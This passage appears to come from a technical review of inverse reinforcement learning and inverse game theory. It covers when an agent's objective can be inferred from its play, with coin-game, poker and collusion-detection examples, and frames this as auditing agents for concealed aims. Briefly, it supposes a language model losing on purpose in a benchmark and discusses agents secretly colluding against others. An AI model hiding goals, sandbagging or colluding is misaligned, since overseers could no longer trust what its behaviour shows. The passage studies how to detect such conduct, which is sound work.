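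Under any of the three models, the observer can infer the wrong reward if they are wrong about the discount rate (how much less the agent values a reward for each step of delay) or the dynamics (how actions change the situation). In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measured the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies identically, to 1. They found that however small the error in the discount rate or the dynamics, the distance between the true and inferred rewards can be about 0.5, which they describe as nearly orthogonal. In 2022, they had expected that small errors of these kinds would still give a similar ranking of policies.

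Potential shaping, which changes a reward without changing the ranking of policies, explains how a tiny error can do so much damage. It assigns any number Φ to each situation. At every step, it adds γΦ for the situation the agent enters and subtracts Φ for the one it leaves, where γ is the discount rate. Over a whole course of play, these changes cancel except for a fixed amount that depends on the starting point, so the observer can't tell the altered reward from the original. But if the observer assumes that γ is 0.90 and the true value is 0.89, an extra 0.01 × Φ remains at each step. Φ has no upper limit, and at 10,000 the remainder is 100 points per step, which could outweigh the real reward.

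Skalse and Abate also prove that, for the logit response and every other continuous model, small errors in the observed policy can lead to large errors in the inferred reward. For example, an agent that barely prefers one of two moves might choose it 50.1% of the time. An observer who estimates 49.9% would infer the opposite preference.

These are worst cases, and they depend on allowing a very wide range of rewards. An observer who considers only weighted sums of chips, hands and folds excludes most of the strange rewards that potential shaping produces. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the range may avoid some of the problems, if the true reward stays within it. The discount rate also hardly matters within a single poker hand. Errors about the dynamics matter more in games, because opponents' fixed policies are part of the dynamics an agent faces, so even a slightly wrong account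 of those opponents removes the guarantee.

### High stakes or steady play

In the logit formula, η appears only multiplied by the payoff. If we multiply every payoff by 10 and divide η by 10, each move keeps the same probability. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, point out that an observer can't distinguish a highly rational agent playing for low stakes from an erratic one playing for high stakes. In their notation, which uses a temperature τ = 1/η, an observer can infer only the ratio of reward to temperature from the play.

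Their method works on two-player zero-sum games in which the reward is a weighted sum of known features. It takes three steps:

1. Estimate each player's policy by counting its moves.
2. Use the fact that the logarithm of the odds between two moves equals the difference in their expected payoffs divided by τ. This gives a set of linear equations, and least squares then gives the ratio of the reward weights to τ.
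3. Assume a total size for the reward weights, such as 1, and rescale the ratio to match. The rescaling also gives τ.

The equations must contain enough information to determine every weight, and the players must not be choosing completely at random.

Virk and colleagues tested the method on simulated games with 10 moves per player, 5 features and a true temperature of 2. With 10,000 samples, the method estimated the temperature itself and had a reward error of 0.12. An existing method had an error of 0.14 when given the true temperature, 0.50 when given a temperature of 1, and 1.04 when given a temperature of 4. The last two errors are almost exactly what halving or doubling a reward of size 1 would produce, so the proportions between the weights were still about right.

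The reward's direction, meaning the relative weights on its features, can also be estimated accurately when the guess about the reward's size is wrong. Virk and colleagues tried guesses from one tenth to ten times the true size, and the estimated direction stayed accurate throughout, but the estimated temperature was wrong by the same factor as the guess. An observer might therefore learn that a poker program gives a fold three times as much weight as a chip, but not the absolute size of either weight. The simulated players followed the logit model exactly, so the experiments don't show how accurate the estimated direction would be under other kinds of error.

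A separate skill test doesn't fully solve the problem of scale. A value of η measured in a game for chips depends on how much the agent cares about chips. An observer who uses the same value in a negotiation will infer the right stakes only if the agent cares about the two games in the way the observer assumes.

### Blunders and false beliefs

Under the logit response, mistakes are independent and costly ones are rare, but a flaw in a program produces the same mistake every time. Suppose the poker program's objective is to win chips, but a bug makes it misread flushes. Folding a flush costs it 10 chips, and the observer assumes that η is 0.3 per chip. Under the logit response, a program trying to win chips would fold a flush about 5% of the time, while one with an equally strong aversion to winning with flushes would fold it about 95% of the time. Each fold therefore multiplies the odds in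 favour of the aversion by about 20. Even if the observer initially gave the aversion a probability of one in a million, it would be the more likely explanation after five folds.

Armstrong and Mindermann warn that failing to reach an achievable goal doesn't show that the agent wanted to fail. The observer can avoid this mistake by adding "wants chips but misreads flushes" to the list of candidate explanations. The observer could also test this directly by asking the program which of two hands is stronger.

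An agent can also reason well from a false belief about what others want. A seller that holds out for a high price may be greedy, or may wrongly believe that the buyer is desperate. *Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives* (Khan, Li and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) gives the example of two cars on a two-lane road. Both drivers want to be in the same lane, but each is wrong about which lane the other wants. They drive overcautiously and block each other. An observer who assumes that the drivers know each other's objectives might conclude that both want to stay where they are.

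Khan and colleagues call that kind of analysis level-1 inference. In their level-2 version, each agent has its own objective and an estimate of every other agent's objective. Each agent works out the equilibrium of the game it believes it is playing, then carries out its own part. The observer looks for the combination of objectives and estimates that best explains the moves. With two agents, the observer must infer two objectives and two estimates, instead of just the two objectives. For a simple class of games, Khan and colleagues prove a lower bound on the error of level-1 inference that depends on how much the agents' views of the game differ.

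In a simulated lane change, the level-1 and level-2 methods both wrongly estimated at first that the cars were aiming for the middle of the road. The level-2 method also inferred that each driver thought the other was heading there, which explained the standoff but was false. Several explanations can fit such a record about equally well, and the search may return the wrong one. As the cars kept moving, both methods found the true target lanes, so level-1 inference recovered the objectives despite its false assumption. Only the level-2 method could show that false beliefs had caused the standoff. It recovered one driver's belief accurately but the other's only roughly, because the second belief no longer affected the driving once the cars had separated.

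## Checking whether the play can settle the question

If two objectives lead to the same moves, every move is equally probable under both (a likelihood ratio of one), so an observer can't tell them apart from any record of play. The observer can look for such pairs before estimating anything by working out how the agent would play under each objective. An objective is identifiable if an observer could single it out with unlimited data of the available kind. Otherwise, the observer can at most recover the feasible set, which contains every objective consistent with the data.

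### Payoffs that differ without changing the play

The all-zero reward, which fits anything a single agent does, causes the same trouble in games. Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* that if all the players have constant payoffs, any combination of policies is a Nash equilibrium. No record of equilibrium play can therefore rule out constant payoffs. Goktas and colleagues deal with this by assuming a formula for the payoffs with some unknown parameters, but the formula has to exclude constant payoffs. A weighted sum of chips, hands and folds allows them, because all three weights could be zero, so an observer who uses one must also fix the overall size of the weights at a nonzero value.

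Less empty objectives can be just as hard to separate. Tewolde (2021), in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*, gives the example of a two-player game with payoffs in dollars. The first player's best responses stay the same if we multiply all its payoffs by 5. They also stay the same if we add 10 dollars to every outcome in which the second player uses its third strategy. In general, if $a_i$ is the player's own move and $a_{-i}$ stands for everyone else's, we can replace its payoff $u_i$ with

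$$u_i'(a_i, a_{-i}) = \alpha\, u_i(a_i, a_{-i}) + c(a_{-i}), \qquad \alpha > 0$$

The amount $c$ can be different for each combination of moves the other players make. It has no effect because a player compares its own moves while holding the others' moves fixed, so $c$ is the same for every move it compares. Tewolde proved that, among changes that alter each player's payoff at each outcome separately, no other change preserves the Nash equilibria in every game, though other changes can preserve them in particular games.

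The term $c$ can include strong preferences that don't show in the agent's play. Suppose a trading agent submits sealed bids and badly wants its rival to bid high, for reasons unrelated to its own profit. In a single round it can't affect the rival's bid, so it bids as a purely profit-seeking agent would. The preference can show only if the agent can influence its rival, for example through messages or repeated rounds.

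Games that last many moves allow another change, the potential shaping described earlier. If $s$ is the situation before a move $a$ and $s'$ the situation after it, the altered reward is

$$R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

In a game that ends, Φ must be zero at the end for the changes to cancel in the way already described.

Suppose a bot in a war game gets one point for winning, with no discounting, and Φ is 10 whenever the bot holds a certain hill and 0 otherwise, including at the end of the game. The altered reward gives the bot 10 points for taking the hill and takes them away when it loses the hill or the game ends. The bot plays exactly as before. An observer who recovered this version of the reward and noticed only the 10-point bonus might conclude that the bot wants the hill for its own sake.

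### What the standard models leave open

In their 2024 work on partial identifiability, Skalse and Abate worked out the full ambiguity about the reward of a single agent in a Markov decision process. Besides potential shaping, they describe moving reward between chance outcomes. If a card is equally likely to be red or black, an agent that gets 1 point either way acts like one that gets 11 for red and loses 9 for black, because both average 1 point. Rewards for events that never happen can also take any value.

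If the agent gives a logit response and the observer knows η, two rewards produce the same policy exactly when they differ by these two kinds of change. The same holds for maximum causal entropy with a known weight on varied behaviour. If η is unknown, the observer also can't determine the reward's scale.

Exact best play leaves much more about the reward undetermined, because the reward can change in any way that keeps the same moves best in every situation. An observer who sees a perfect poker program raise learns that raising was best, but not whether folding would have been slightly worse or disastrous. A program that sometimes errs reveals this, because under the logit response it makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones. Skalse and Abate show that even a complete list of the best moves generally leaves the ranking of the other policies undetermined, unless there is only one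 situation with two possible moves. If several moves are equally good and the agent uses only some of them, the observer can't even be sure of identifying all the best policies.

For the logit response, the remaining ambiguity does no harm as long as the setting stays the same, because every reward in the feasible set ranks the agent's policies in the same order. If the dynamics change, the rankings may differ. Suppose one feasible reward adds 1,000 points for a red card and subtracts 1,000 for a black one. With equal chances, these cancel. If the chance of red rises to 51%, the agent expects an extra 20 points per draw, which could outweigh everything else it wants.

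Skalse and Abate prove that any change in the dynamics, however small, allows the worst kind of disagreement. Under the new dynamics, the feasible set contains rewards whose distance is arbitrarily close to 1, the value for opposite rankings. Changing the discount rate has the same effect wherever the agent's moves affect what happens next. A new opponent also counts as a change in the dynamics. These results again describe worst cases over all possible rewards.

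### A coin game

A small game makes it possible to follow the ambiguity through in full. Row and Column each show one side of a coin at the same time, with these payoffs:

| | Column shows heads | Column shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Row shows heads | Row gets x, Column gets 0 | Row gets 0, Column gets 1 |
| Row shows tails | Row gets 0, Column gets 1 | Row gets 1, Column gets 0 |

Row wants the coins to match and Column wants them to differ. The observer knows everything except x, which is positive and measures how much Row values a match on heads.

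Let $p$ be the probability that Row shows heads and $q$ the probability that Column does. In equilibrium, each player must be indifferent between heads and tails. Column expects $1-p$ from heads and $p$ from tails, so

$$1 - p = p \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Row expects $qx$ from heads and $1-q$ from tails, so

$$qx = 1 - q \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = \frac{1}{1+x}$$

Row shows heads half the time whatever x is. Column shows heads half the time if x is 1, a quarter of the time if x is 3, and a tenth of the time if x is 9. Row's preference for heads is visible only in Column's play, as it was with the seeker and hider.

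An observer who trusts the equilibrium model can solve the second equation for x, which gives $x = (1-q)/q$. If Column shows heads in 100 of 1,000 rounds, the estimate is 9, with a 95% range of roughly 7.4 to 11.3. Row's 1,000 moves do not improve this estimate. The estimate also depends on Column knowing what Row wants. If Column wrongly believes that x is 9, the estimate will reflect that belief instead of the true value.

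Even with both players' records, the equilibrium conditions don't establish whether Row wants the coins to match or differ. A different Row might lose 9 when both coins show heads, lose 1 when both show tails, and otherwise get 0. This Row wants the coins to differ, just as Column does. It is indifferent when $9q = 1-q$, so $q$ is again 0.1, and Column is still indifferent when Row shows heads half the time. The same frequencies are therefore an equilibrium for a Row with the opposite aim. Two players who both want different coins would probably find a better equilibrium, such as one always showing heads and the other tails, but Nash equilibrium alone doesn't require them to.

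Rare moves cause a separate difficulty. In an exact equilibrium, all the moves a player sometimes uses must be equally good for it, whereas a move it never uses can be worse by any amount. If Row never shows heads, the feasible set includes rewards that make heads terrible, but if Row shows heads even once in a million rounds, the set excludes all of those rewards.

*Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (Barbara, Poiani et al., 2026) proves that, because of this jump, no method can reliably learn the feasible set from a limited sample without further assumptions. An observer needs about 3,000 rounds for a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-thousand move at least once, and about 3 million for a one-in-a-million move. One solution is to assume a minimum probability for every move that the players use. Another is to require only that each player comes within some margin of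 its best response. The feasible set then stops jumping, but the smaller the margin, the more data the observer needs.

### One opponent and two unknowns

Now suppose that Column shows heads half the time regardless of what Row does, and that Row gives a logit response. Row expects $0.5x$ from heads and $0.5$ from tails, so

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{heads})}{P(\text{tails})} = \eta\,(0.5x - 0.5)$$

Row's own moves now carry information about x. If Row shows heads in 98.2% of rounds, the log-odds of heads are 4. That fits x = 9 with η = 1, since 1 × (4.5 − 0.5) = 4. It also fits x = 5 with η = 2, since 2 × (2.5 − 0.5) = 4. Any pair with $x = 1 + 8/\eta$ fits, including x = 17 with η = 0.5 and x = 3 with η = 4.

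More rounds against this Column would give a more precise estimate of the log-odds but wouldn't help the observer choose among these pairs. This is worse than the loss of scale described earlier, because the observer can't tell even how much more Row values heads than tails when a match on tails is worth 1 under every pair. A second Column with different habits can separate the pairs, as the later discussion of choosing opponents shows.

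### Counting equations in larger games

Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, apply the same log-odds calculation to zero-sum games of any size. Let the first player have $m$ moves and the second $n$. Write $Q(a,b)$ for what the first player wins from the second when they choose $a$ and $b$, and $\mu(a)$ and $\nu(b)$ for the probabilities of those moves. If both players give logit responses with the same η, comparing each of the first player's other moves with move 1 gives one equation:

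$$\sum_b \left[Q(a,b) - Q(1,b)\right]\nu(b) = \frac{1}{\eta}\ln\frac{\mu(a)}{\mu(1)}, \qquad a = 2, \dots, m$$

The second player loses whatever the first one wins, so its equations have the opposite sign:

$$\sum_a \left[Q(a,b) - Q(a,1)\right]\mu(a) = -\frac{1}{\eta}\ln\frac{\nu(b)}{\nu(1)}, \qquad b = 2, \dots, n$$

An observer can estimate μ and ν by counting moves. If η is also known, the payoffs are the only unknowns, and the equations are linear in them. One player provides $m-1$ equations and the other $n-1$, or $m+n-2$ in all. A 3-by-3 game therefore gives four equations for nine payoffs, and a 10-by-10 game gives 18 equations for 100 payoffs.

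Rock-paper-scissors shows that players with different objectives can play the same way. With the usual payoffs of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie, both players throw each shape a third of the time. A second version adds 5 points to the first player's payoff when both throw rock or both throw paper, and subtracts 5 when one throws rock and the other paper. The second player's payoff changes by the opposite amount. Against an opponent who throws each shape equally often, these changes average to zero for every shape, so both players still throw each shape a third of the time. An observer would see the same play in both versions, even though in the second the first player prefers a tie on rock to any win and loses 4 points when its paper beats a rock.

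Recovering the payoffs requires some known structure that reduces the number of unknowns. Liao and colleagues assume that every payoff is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, which leaves only the $d$ weights to find. Substituting this sum into the equations gives a table of coefficients with one row per equation and one column per weight. The weights are identifiable exactly when the table has rank $d$, meaning that no column is a linear combination of the others.

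There must therefore be at least as many equations as weights, but that isn't enough. If one feature were the pattern of extra points in the rock-paper-scissors example, its column would contain only zeros, so its weight could be anything. An observer needs only the features and the move frequencies to run this check, and can do so before estimating the weights.

Liao and colleagues tested the method on simulated players with η set to 0.5, repeating each test 100 times with between 1,000 and a million samples. In a 4-by-6 game with two weights, the errors in the weights and payoffs shrank at about the expected rate, in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples. In a 6-by-6 game with six weights, the estimated payoffs didn't necessarily approach the true ones, because too few of the ten equations were independent. The equilibrium calculated from the estimates still approached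 the true one, so the method predicted the players' behaviour correctly even when its payoffs were wrong.

Another simulation used a game with four possible situations, six steps and five moves for each player. As the number of samples rose from 10,000 to 100,000, the error in predicted play fell from 0.0071 to 0.0024, and the error in the reward fell from 2.46 to 1.44. The two errors are in different units, but their percentage falls can be compared. The square-root rule predicts a fall of 68% with ten times the data. The error in play fell by 66% and the error in the reward by 41%. The reward error may have fallen more slowly because the play only partly determines the reward, but the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

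### Rewards averaged over the opponent's moves

The shortage of equations isn't peculiar to zero-sum games. Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show what an observer can learn when players with any mixture of shared and opposed interests give logit responses. For a single round, their result comes to

$$\sum_b \nu(b)\,R(a,b) = \frac{1}{\eta}\ln \mu(a) + Z$$

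where $Z$ is the same for all the agent's moves. In longer games, the equation also includes the value of the situations that might follow. The left-hand side is the agent's reward for move $a$, averaged over what the opponent does. An observer can learn how this average differs from one move to another, but not the separate rewards that go into it.

In the coin game, this means that an observer can confuse a Row that wants to match Column with one that just prefers heads. When Column shows heads half the time, a Row that gets 9 for a match on heads expects 4.5 from showing heads, and so does a Row that gets 4.5 for showing heads whatever Column does. If both have the same η and the same payoff for matching tails, they play identically.

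Freihaut and Ramponi use the Stag Hunt, a standard game about cooperation, to show how misleading a single equilibrium can be. In one version, two hunters get 3 each if both choose stag, 1 each if both choose hare, and nothing if they choose differently. Both choosing stag is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing hare. An observer who always sees them choose stag can infer from the equilibrium conditions only that neither would gain by switching alone. The rewards for choosing hare together could be anything, including −10 each, in which case both choosing hare would not be an equilibrium. An observer who relied on that reward would misjudge what the hunters might do in other situations.

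Noisy play narrows down the payoffs considerably in this example. Suppose one hunter chooses stag 78% of the time and the other 89%, and the observer knows that their rationality parameters are 0.5 and 1, respectively, and that they have the same payoffs. Each hunter's play then gives an equation for the same payoffs, but with a partner who behaves differently. Solving the two equations shows that matching a partner who hunts stag is worth 3 more than not matching, and that matching one who hunts hare is worth about 1 more. These are the true differences. The observer still doesn't know the four payoffs themselves, but the only remaining uncertainty is an amount added to both payoffs for each choice by the partner. Tewolde's result shows that these amounts don't affect play.

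Freihaut and Ramponi also find a class of zero-sum games in which an observer can recover the reward up to a constant. In these games, the reward is the sum of a part that depends on the first player's move and a part that depends on the second's. This restriction is strong because, within a single round, a player's best move is the same whatever the opponent does. That rules out the coin game, rock-paper-scissors and any other game in which a player tries to match or avoid the opponent's move.

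### When the ambiguity matters

Most of this ambiguity is harmless for predicting an agent's next moves against the same opponents. Under the logit response with a known η, every reward in the feasible set gives the same forecast. If the observer instead assumes exact best play, the constant payoff permits any move and so predicts nothing. Rescaling and potential shaping are also harmless against new opponents, provided that η changes to match the new scale and the discount rate stays the same. But confusing a wish to match on heads with a plain liking for heads can lead to wrong predictions, because the two produce different play once Column's habits change.

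An auditor who suspects a concealed aim should work out, before reading the record, how the agent would play under the stated objective and under the suspected one, against the opponents it actually faced. If the play would be the same, the agent's moves can't settle the question. Suppose a developer states that Row values both kinds of match equally, so that x is 1, and an auditor suspects that x is 9. In equilibrium, Row shows heads half the time in either case, so even a million of its moves would neither support the suspicion nor count against it.

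Some ambiguities that don't affect prediction still matter to an auditor. Rescaling leaves the agent's aims in the same proportions, but the auditor may need to know whether the agent wants something enough to risk a penalty outside the game. A wish about what the opponent does has no effect on the agent's play in a single simultaneous round, yet it could be what the auditor is looking for. To detect it, the auditor needs records of play in which the agent could influence its opponent. Potential shaping can raise a false alarm, as with the war-game bot's apparent desire for the hill. Before treating such a bonus as an aim, the auditor should check whether the agent always loses it later.

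An observer can sometimes answer the question without identifying the objective. Barbara and colleagues favour estimating the whole set of feasible payoffs and bringing in other knowledge afterwards, instead of choosing one payoff at the start. In the logit version of the coin game, the observer can't tell whether x is 3, 9 or 17, but every value that fits is greater than 1. So if the payoffs have the form in the table, Row values a match on heads more than a match on tails.

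The same approach works when the objective is a weighted sum of features. The observer can calculate the smallest and largest weights that the feasible set allows for a suspected aim, such as forcing folds. If both are positive, the agent has that aim under every explanation that fits the play and the assumed model. If the range includes zero, the agent may not have that aim.

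## Working from poker hands

Most poker research assumes that a player wants to win chips and uses the record of play to infer how that player bets, bluffs and folds. Its evidence about hidden goals is therefore indirect. It shows how well an observer can recover a policy when many cards stay face down, and how much policies can differ when the objective is the same. The main exception is work on secret collusion, where two players at a table of three or more care about each other's chips as well as their own.

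### One objective, many styles

Kuhn poker, which Harold Kuhn published in 1950, is small enough to solve by hand. The deck is a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put in one chip and receive one card. The first player can bet another chip or check, which means passing without a bet. After a bet, the second player either calls by matching it or folds and loses the pot. After a check, the second player may bet, and the first then calls or folds. If nobody folds, the higher card wins. *AlphaExploitem* (2026), a study of programs that exploit weak play, sets out the equilibrium policies, which come to this:

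| Probability of | Jack | Queen | King |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player opening with a bet | α | 0 | 3α |
| First player calling after a check and a bet | 0 | 1/3 + α | 1 |
| Second player betting after a check | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| Second player calling a bet | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |

Here α can be any number from 0 to 1/3. Whatever it is, the first player loses 1/18 of a chip per hand on average.

α makes no difference because, with either a jack or a king, the first player gets the same average result from betting as from checking. If it checks a jack, it loses its one chip, either by folding to a bet or by having the lower card. If it bets a jack against a queen, it wins one chip two times in three and loses two chips otherwise, which averages zero. Against a king, it loses two. Betting a jack therefore also loses one chip on average. With a king, betting and checking both win 7/6 of a chip on average.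 The three-to-one ratio of king bets to jack bets protects the first player from exploitation, because one opening bet in four is then a bluff, and a second player with a queen loses one chip on average whether it calls or folds.

A first player with α at 0 never opens with a bet, while one with α at 1/3 bets every king and a third of its jacks. One looks timid and the other aggressive, but they have the same objective and do equally well. A change in bluffing rate is therefore not evidence that the goal has changed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a simulation in which the average policies of learning algorithms kept moving along Kuhn's family of equilibria, changing their bluffing rates, although the payoffs stayed fixed.

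The second player has only one equilibrium policy, so a lasting change in its bluffing means it has left equilibrium. But this isn't good evidence of a new goal, because a player who wants chips should leave equilibrium to exploit a weak opponent. Moves that cost chips whatever the opponent holds are better evidence. In Kuhn poker, calling a bet with a jack always loses an extra chip, and folding a king always gives up a winning hand. A player that regularly does either has some other objective or a flaw like the flush-misreading bug described earlier.

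### Estimating a policy when folded cards stay hidden

Southey, Bowling and colleagues (2012), in *Bayes' Bluff*, which they first presented in 2005, applied Bayes' rule to complete poker policies. They assume that the deal is fair and that the opponent's policy doesn't change. A policy β gives a probability β(b | d, z) to each action b, where d is the opponent's private cards and z is everything public at that point. If the hand ends in a showdown, the observer sees d, and the probability of the hand under β is proportional to

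$$\prod_i \beta(b_i \mid d, z_i)$$

The deal and the observer's own moves are equally probable under every β, so they drop out. If someone folds, d stays hidden, and the observer has to add up the probabilities for every set of cards the opponent could have held:

$$\sum_{d'} \prod_i \beta(b_i \mid d', z_i)$$

The relevant expression then goes into the usual Bayesian update after each hand.

Hands that reach a showdown aren't a fair sample, so skipping the sum and learning only from those hands can mislead. Suppose both players in Kuhn poker follow the equilibrium, with α above zero. A quarter of the first player's opening bets come from a jack. The second player always folds a jack and usually folds a queen, so most of the bets made with a king end without a showdown. Among the opening bets that reach a showdown, 57% come from a jack. Anyone counting only those hands would conclude that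 the first player bluffs more than twice as often as it does.

The prior has to suit the size of the game. For Leduc hold'em, a research game with six cards and two rounds of betting, Southey and colleagues used a separate, broad prior for each decision, centred on equal chances of folding, calling and raising. This doesn't work for Texas hold'em, which has about 10<sup>18</sup> states, because an observer will almost never see the same situation twice. For that game, an expert reduced a whole policy to ten numbers. Five describe how strong a hand the opponent needs to open the betting and to raise, and how often it bluffs, folds, and plays a strong hand slowly as a trap. The other five describe how the opponent thinks its rival plays. All ten concern style or beliefs, so an observer who estimated them perfectly still couldn't tell from them whether the opponent wants chips.

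The program drew 1,000 policies from the prior and updated their probabilities over matches of 200 hands. In Leduc hold'em, it won more than Vexbot, a leading opponent-modelling program of the time, against opponents drawn from the same prior. In Texas hold'em, the two did about equally well, though the Bayesian program had a small advantage late in the match. Southey and colleagues acknowledge that opponents drawn from the prior are the best case for their method. When the Leduc program faced an equilibrium player, which the prior described poorly, one of the 1,000 policies still became much more probable than the rest in fewer than 20 hands. This is the overconfidence described earlier, which occurs when the list of candidates omits the true objective.

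Vexbot had a different weakness. It could start predicting that its opponent always had a winning hand, and would then start folding. Once it folded, it no longer saw the cards that would have corrected this prediction.

### What more data can and can't repair

Drawing a fixed sample of policies causes an error that no amount of play removes, as Ganzfried (2025) proves in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*. In one of his examples, an opponent plays rock, paper and scissors equally often. The observer's sample contains three policies:

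- 20% rock, 40% paper, 40% scissors
- 60% rock, 30% paper, 10% scissors
- 20% rock, 30% paper, 50% scissors

Their average is exactly the true policy. But Bayes' rule gradually puts all the probability on the policy that fits best, which plays 40% paper and 40% scissors. The odds in favour of this policy over its nearest rival take about 214 rounds on average to reach 100 to 1, and the observer is then sure that the opponent plays rock 20% of the time.

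Ganzfried avoids sampling and searches all possible policies for the most probable one. The search is manageable because he describes a policy by the probability $y_r$ it gives to each complete sequence of the opponent's actions, $r$. The method maximises

$$\sum_r (c_r - 1)\ln y_r + \sum_t \ln\Big(\sum_{r \in O_t} q_r\, y_r\Big)$$

The first term is the prior, with $c_r$ at least 1. The second adds up the evidence from each hand $t$, where $O_t$ contains every sequence consistent with what the observer saw and $q_r$ is the relative probability of the cards that sequence $r$ requires. This term again sums over the possible hidden cards. In this form, every local maximum is also a global maximum, so a standard hill-climbing algorithm will reach the best answer.

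He tested the method in Kuhn poker as the first player, against 100 opponents drawn at random from the prior, for 3,000 hands each. The three sampling methods, which come from *Bayes' Bluff*, used ten sampled policies. Average winnings at the end were:

| How the first player chose its policy | Chips per hand |
|---|---|
| Best reply to the opponent's true policy | 0.576 |
| Best reply to Ganzfried's estimate | 0.573 |
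| Best reply to the weighted average of the samples | 0.557 |
| Best reply to one sample, drawn according to its probability | 0.547 |
| Best reply to the most probable sample | 0.537 |
| The equilibrium policy that did best against that opponent | 0.173 |

The opponents played poorly, since even an equilibrium policy made a profit from a seat that loses 1/18 of a chip against good play. The best sampling method collected 97% of the available winnings, even though its estimate can't be relied on to approach the true policy. As in the hide-and-seek experiments, good results didn't require an accurate model of the opponent.

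Ganzfried's guarantee holds only if the player keeps using a set of policies whose combined results would distinguish any two opponent policies. Reaching each of the opponent's decisions isn't enough, and playing the best reply to the current estimate may never produce the missing information. A player at the table can experiment with policies that look less profitable, but someone reading old records can't, and the other players in those records may never have called the bets that would have provided the information.

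### Strong programs and language models

DeepStack and Libratus had beaten professional players at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em by 2017, and Pluribus did the same in the six-player game in 2019. DeepStack and Libratus computed approximate equilibria and didn't depend on studying their opponents. Pluribus learned its basic policy in self-play. Exact solutions weren't necessary. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes the two-player no-limit game as still unsolved despite superhuman play. Because bluffs and odd-looking bets are part of how a very strong program wins chips, they don't suggest a taste for deception.

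Language models now play poker too, and Plomecka and colleagues include the two-player game among the ten on which they rank them. *Poker Arena* (2026) looked at style as well as results, scoring seven models on nine aspects of play over 1,000 hands in 50 tournaments. The top scores were spread across four models. Letting models keep a memory between games helped GPT, hurt Kimi and made no difference to Claude. All seven were playing the same game for the same chips, so an observer shouldn't read such differences as differences in goals.

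Instructions can also change how a model plays without changing its aim. *PokerSkill* (2026) reports that language models played at an expert level, with no further training, when they were given relevant written poker advice at each decision. It tested them over at least 5,000 hands against the superhuman program that *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026) offers to researchers.

Results between two players can be just as misleading. Among the ten models in *Game Arena* (2026), Grok 4 won 90% of the time against GPT-5 mini but had a winning record in only three of its nine pairings. If chips had been worth money, someone might have suspected GPT-5 mini of losing to Grok 4 on purpose. A weakness that Grok 4 happened to exploit would produce the same score. These benchmarks measure how well models win, so they don't test whether an observer could detect a model pursuing another objective.

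### Secret collusion

Two players who secretly share their winnings have an objective that differs from the official payoff, and good reason to hide it. *Automating Collusion Detection in Sequential Games* (Mazrooei, Archibald and Bowling, 2013) defines collusion as deliberate cooperation at the expense of the other players, and distinguishes it from cheating, such as showing a partner one's cards. A colluder might raise every time its partner raises, whatever cards it has, so that the third player must pay more to stay in. Each raise is legal, and an honest player with a good hand might make it too.

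To get colluders to study, they changed the payoff and let counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), the algorithm behind DeepRole, find good policies for the altered game. A player $i$ colluding with $j$ maximised

$$\hat{u}_i = u_i + 0.9\,u_j$$

In her earlier thesis, Mazrooei (2012), in *Collusion Detection in Sequential Games*, explains why the weight shouldn't be too close to 1. Once the third player has folded, partners who value each other's chips as their own don't care who wins the pot, and they start to act at random. With a weight of 0.9, the pair gained an average of 53 thousandths of a big blind per hand according to the paper, or 59 according to the thesis. (The big blind is a compulsory starting bet.)

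The detection method doesn't use this formula or look for any particular trick. It measures how each player's actions affect everyone's prospects, and records the results in a collusion table:

1. Choose a reference policy. Let $V_j(h)$ be what player $j$ would expect to win from point $h$ in the hand if everyone followed that policy from then on.
2. Each time player $k$ acts, calculate how much $V_j$ changes.
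3. Add up the changes caused by $k$'s actions during the hand. This gives the entry for $k$'s effect on $j$:

$$C(j,k) = \sum_{a \text{ by } k} \left[V_j(ha) - V_j(h)\right]$$

4. Do this for every pair, for each player's effect on itself, and for chance, which deals the cards.
5. Average each entry over all the hands that the same players have played together.

Here $ha$ means the hand just after action $a$. The paper gives an example for a single hand:

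| Effect on | A's actions | B's actions | C's actions | Chance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | +13 | +1 | −20 | −9 |
| B | +8 | −6 | +2 | −25 | −21 |
| C | −5 | −7 | −3 | +45 | +30 |

(The published version has +2 for C's effect on A, but its totals and scores require +1.) Each column adds up to zero because the game is zero-sum. C won the hand, so the result alone gives no reason to suspect A and B. The table shows that C won because of the cards, while A and B helped each other and both hurt C.

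Mazrooei and colleagues compute two scores for each pair from the table. The total impact score adds the four entries for the pair's effects on themselves and each other, which for A and B is −3 + 13 + 8 − 6 = 12. The marginal impact score measures how much better each player treats its partner than it treats the third player, which for A and B is (8 + 5) + (13 + 7) = 33. The other two pairs have negative scores on both measures.

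### What the table caught and missed

The test used a three-player form of hold'em with two rounds of betting. It included 14 programs, a strong and a weak version of each of seven kinds. Two kinds were partners in collusion, which played normally when they were apart. Another three kinds were an honest player, a player that defended itself when it met the colluding pair, and a player that always played defensively. The last two were "accidental colluders", which always used a policy designed to help whoever sat on their right or left. Every possible trio played a million hands.

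With each of two reference policies, the strong colluders ranked first or second of the 91 pairs on both scores, and the weak colluders ranked between second and fourth. Catching the weak pair is more impressive, because both members lost money overall. But accidental colluders filled the other places in the top four. With one reference policy, the weak colluders had a total impact score of 38.6 and a pair of accidental colluders had 37.5, with a margin of error of about 15. The method measures the effects of play, and bad play can have the same effects as a secret agreement. Mazrooei and colleagues present it as a way to decide whom human investigators should examine first. An investigator could check whether a player's generosity depends on who is at the table, since the real colluders helped only each other.

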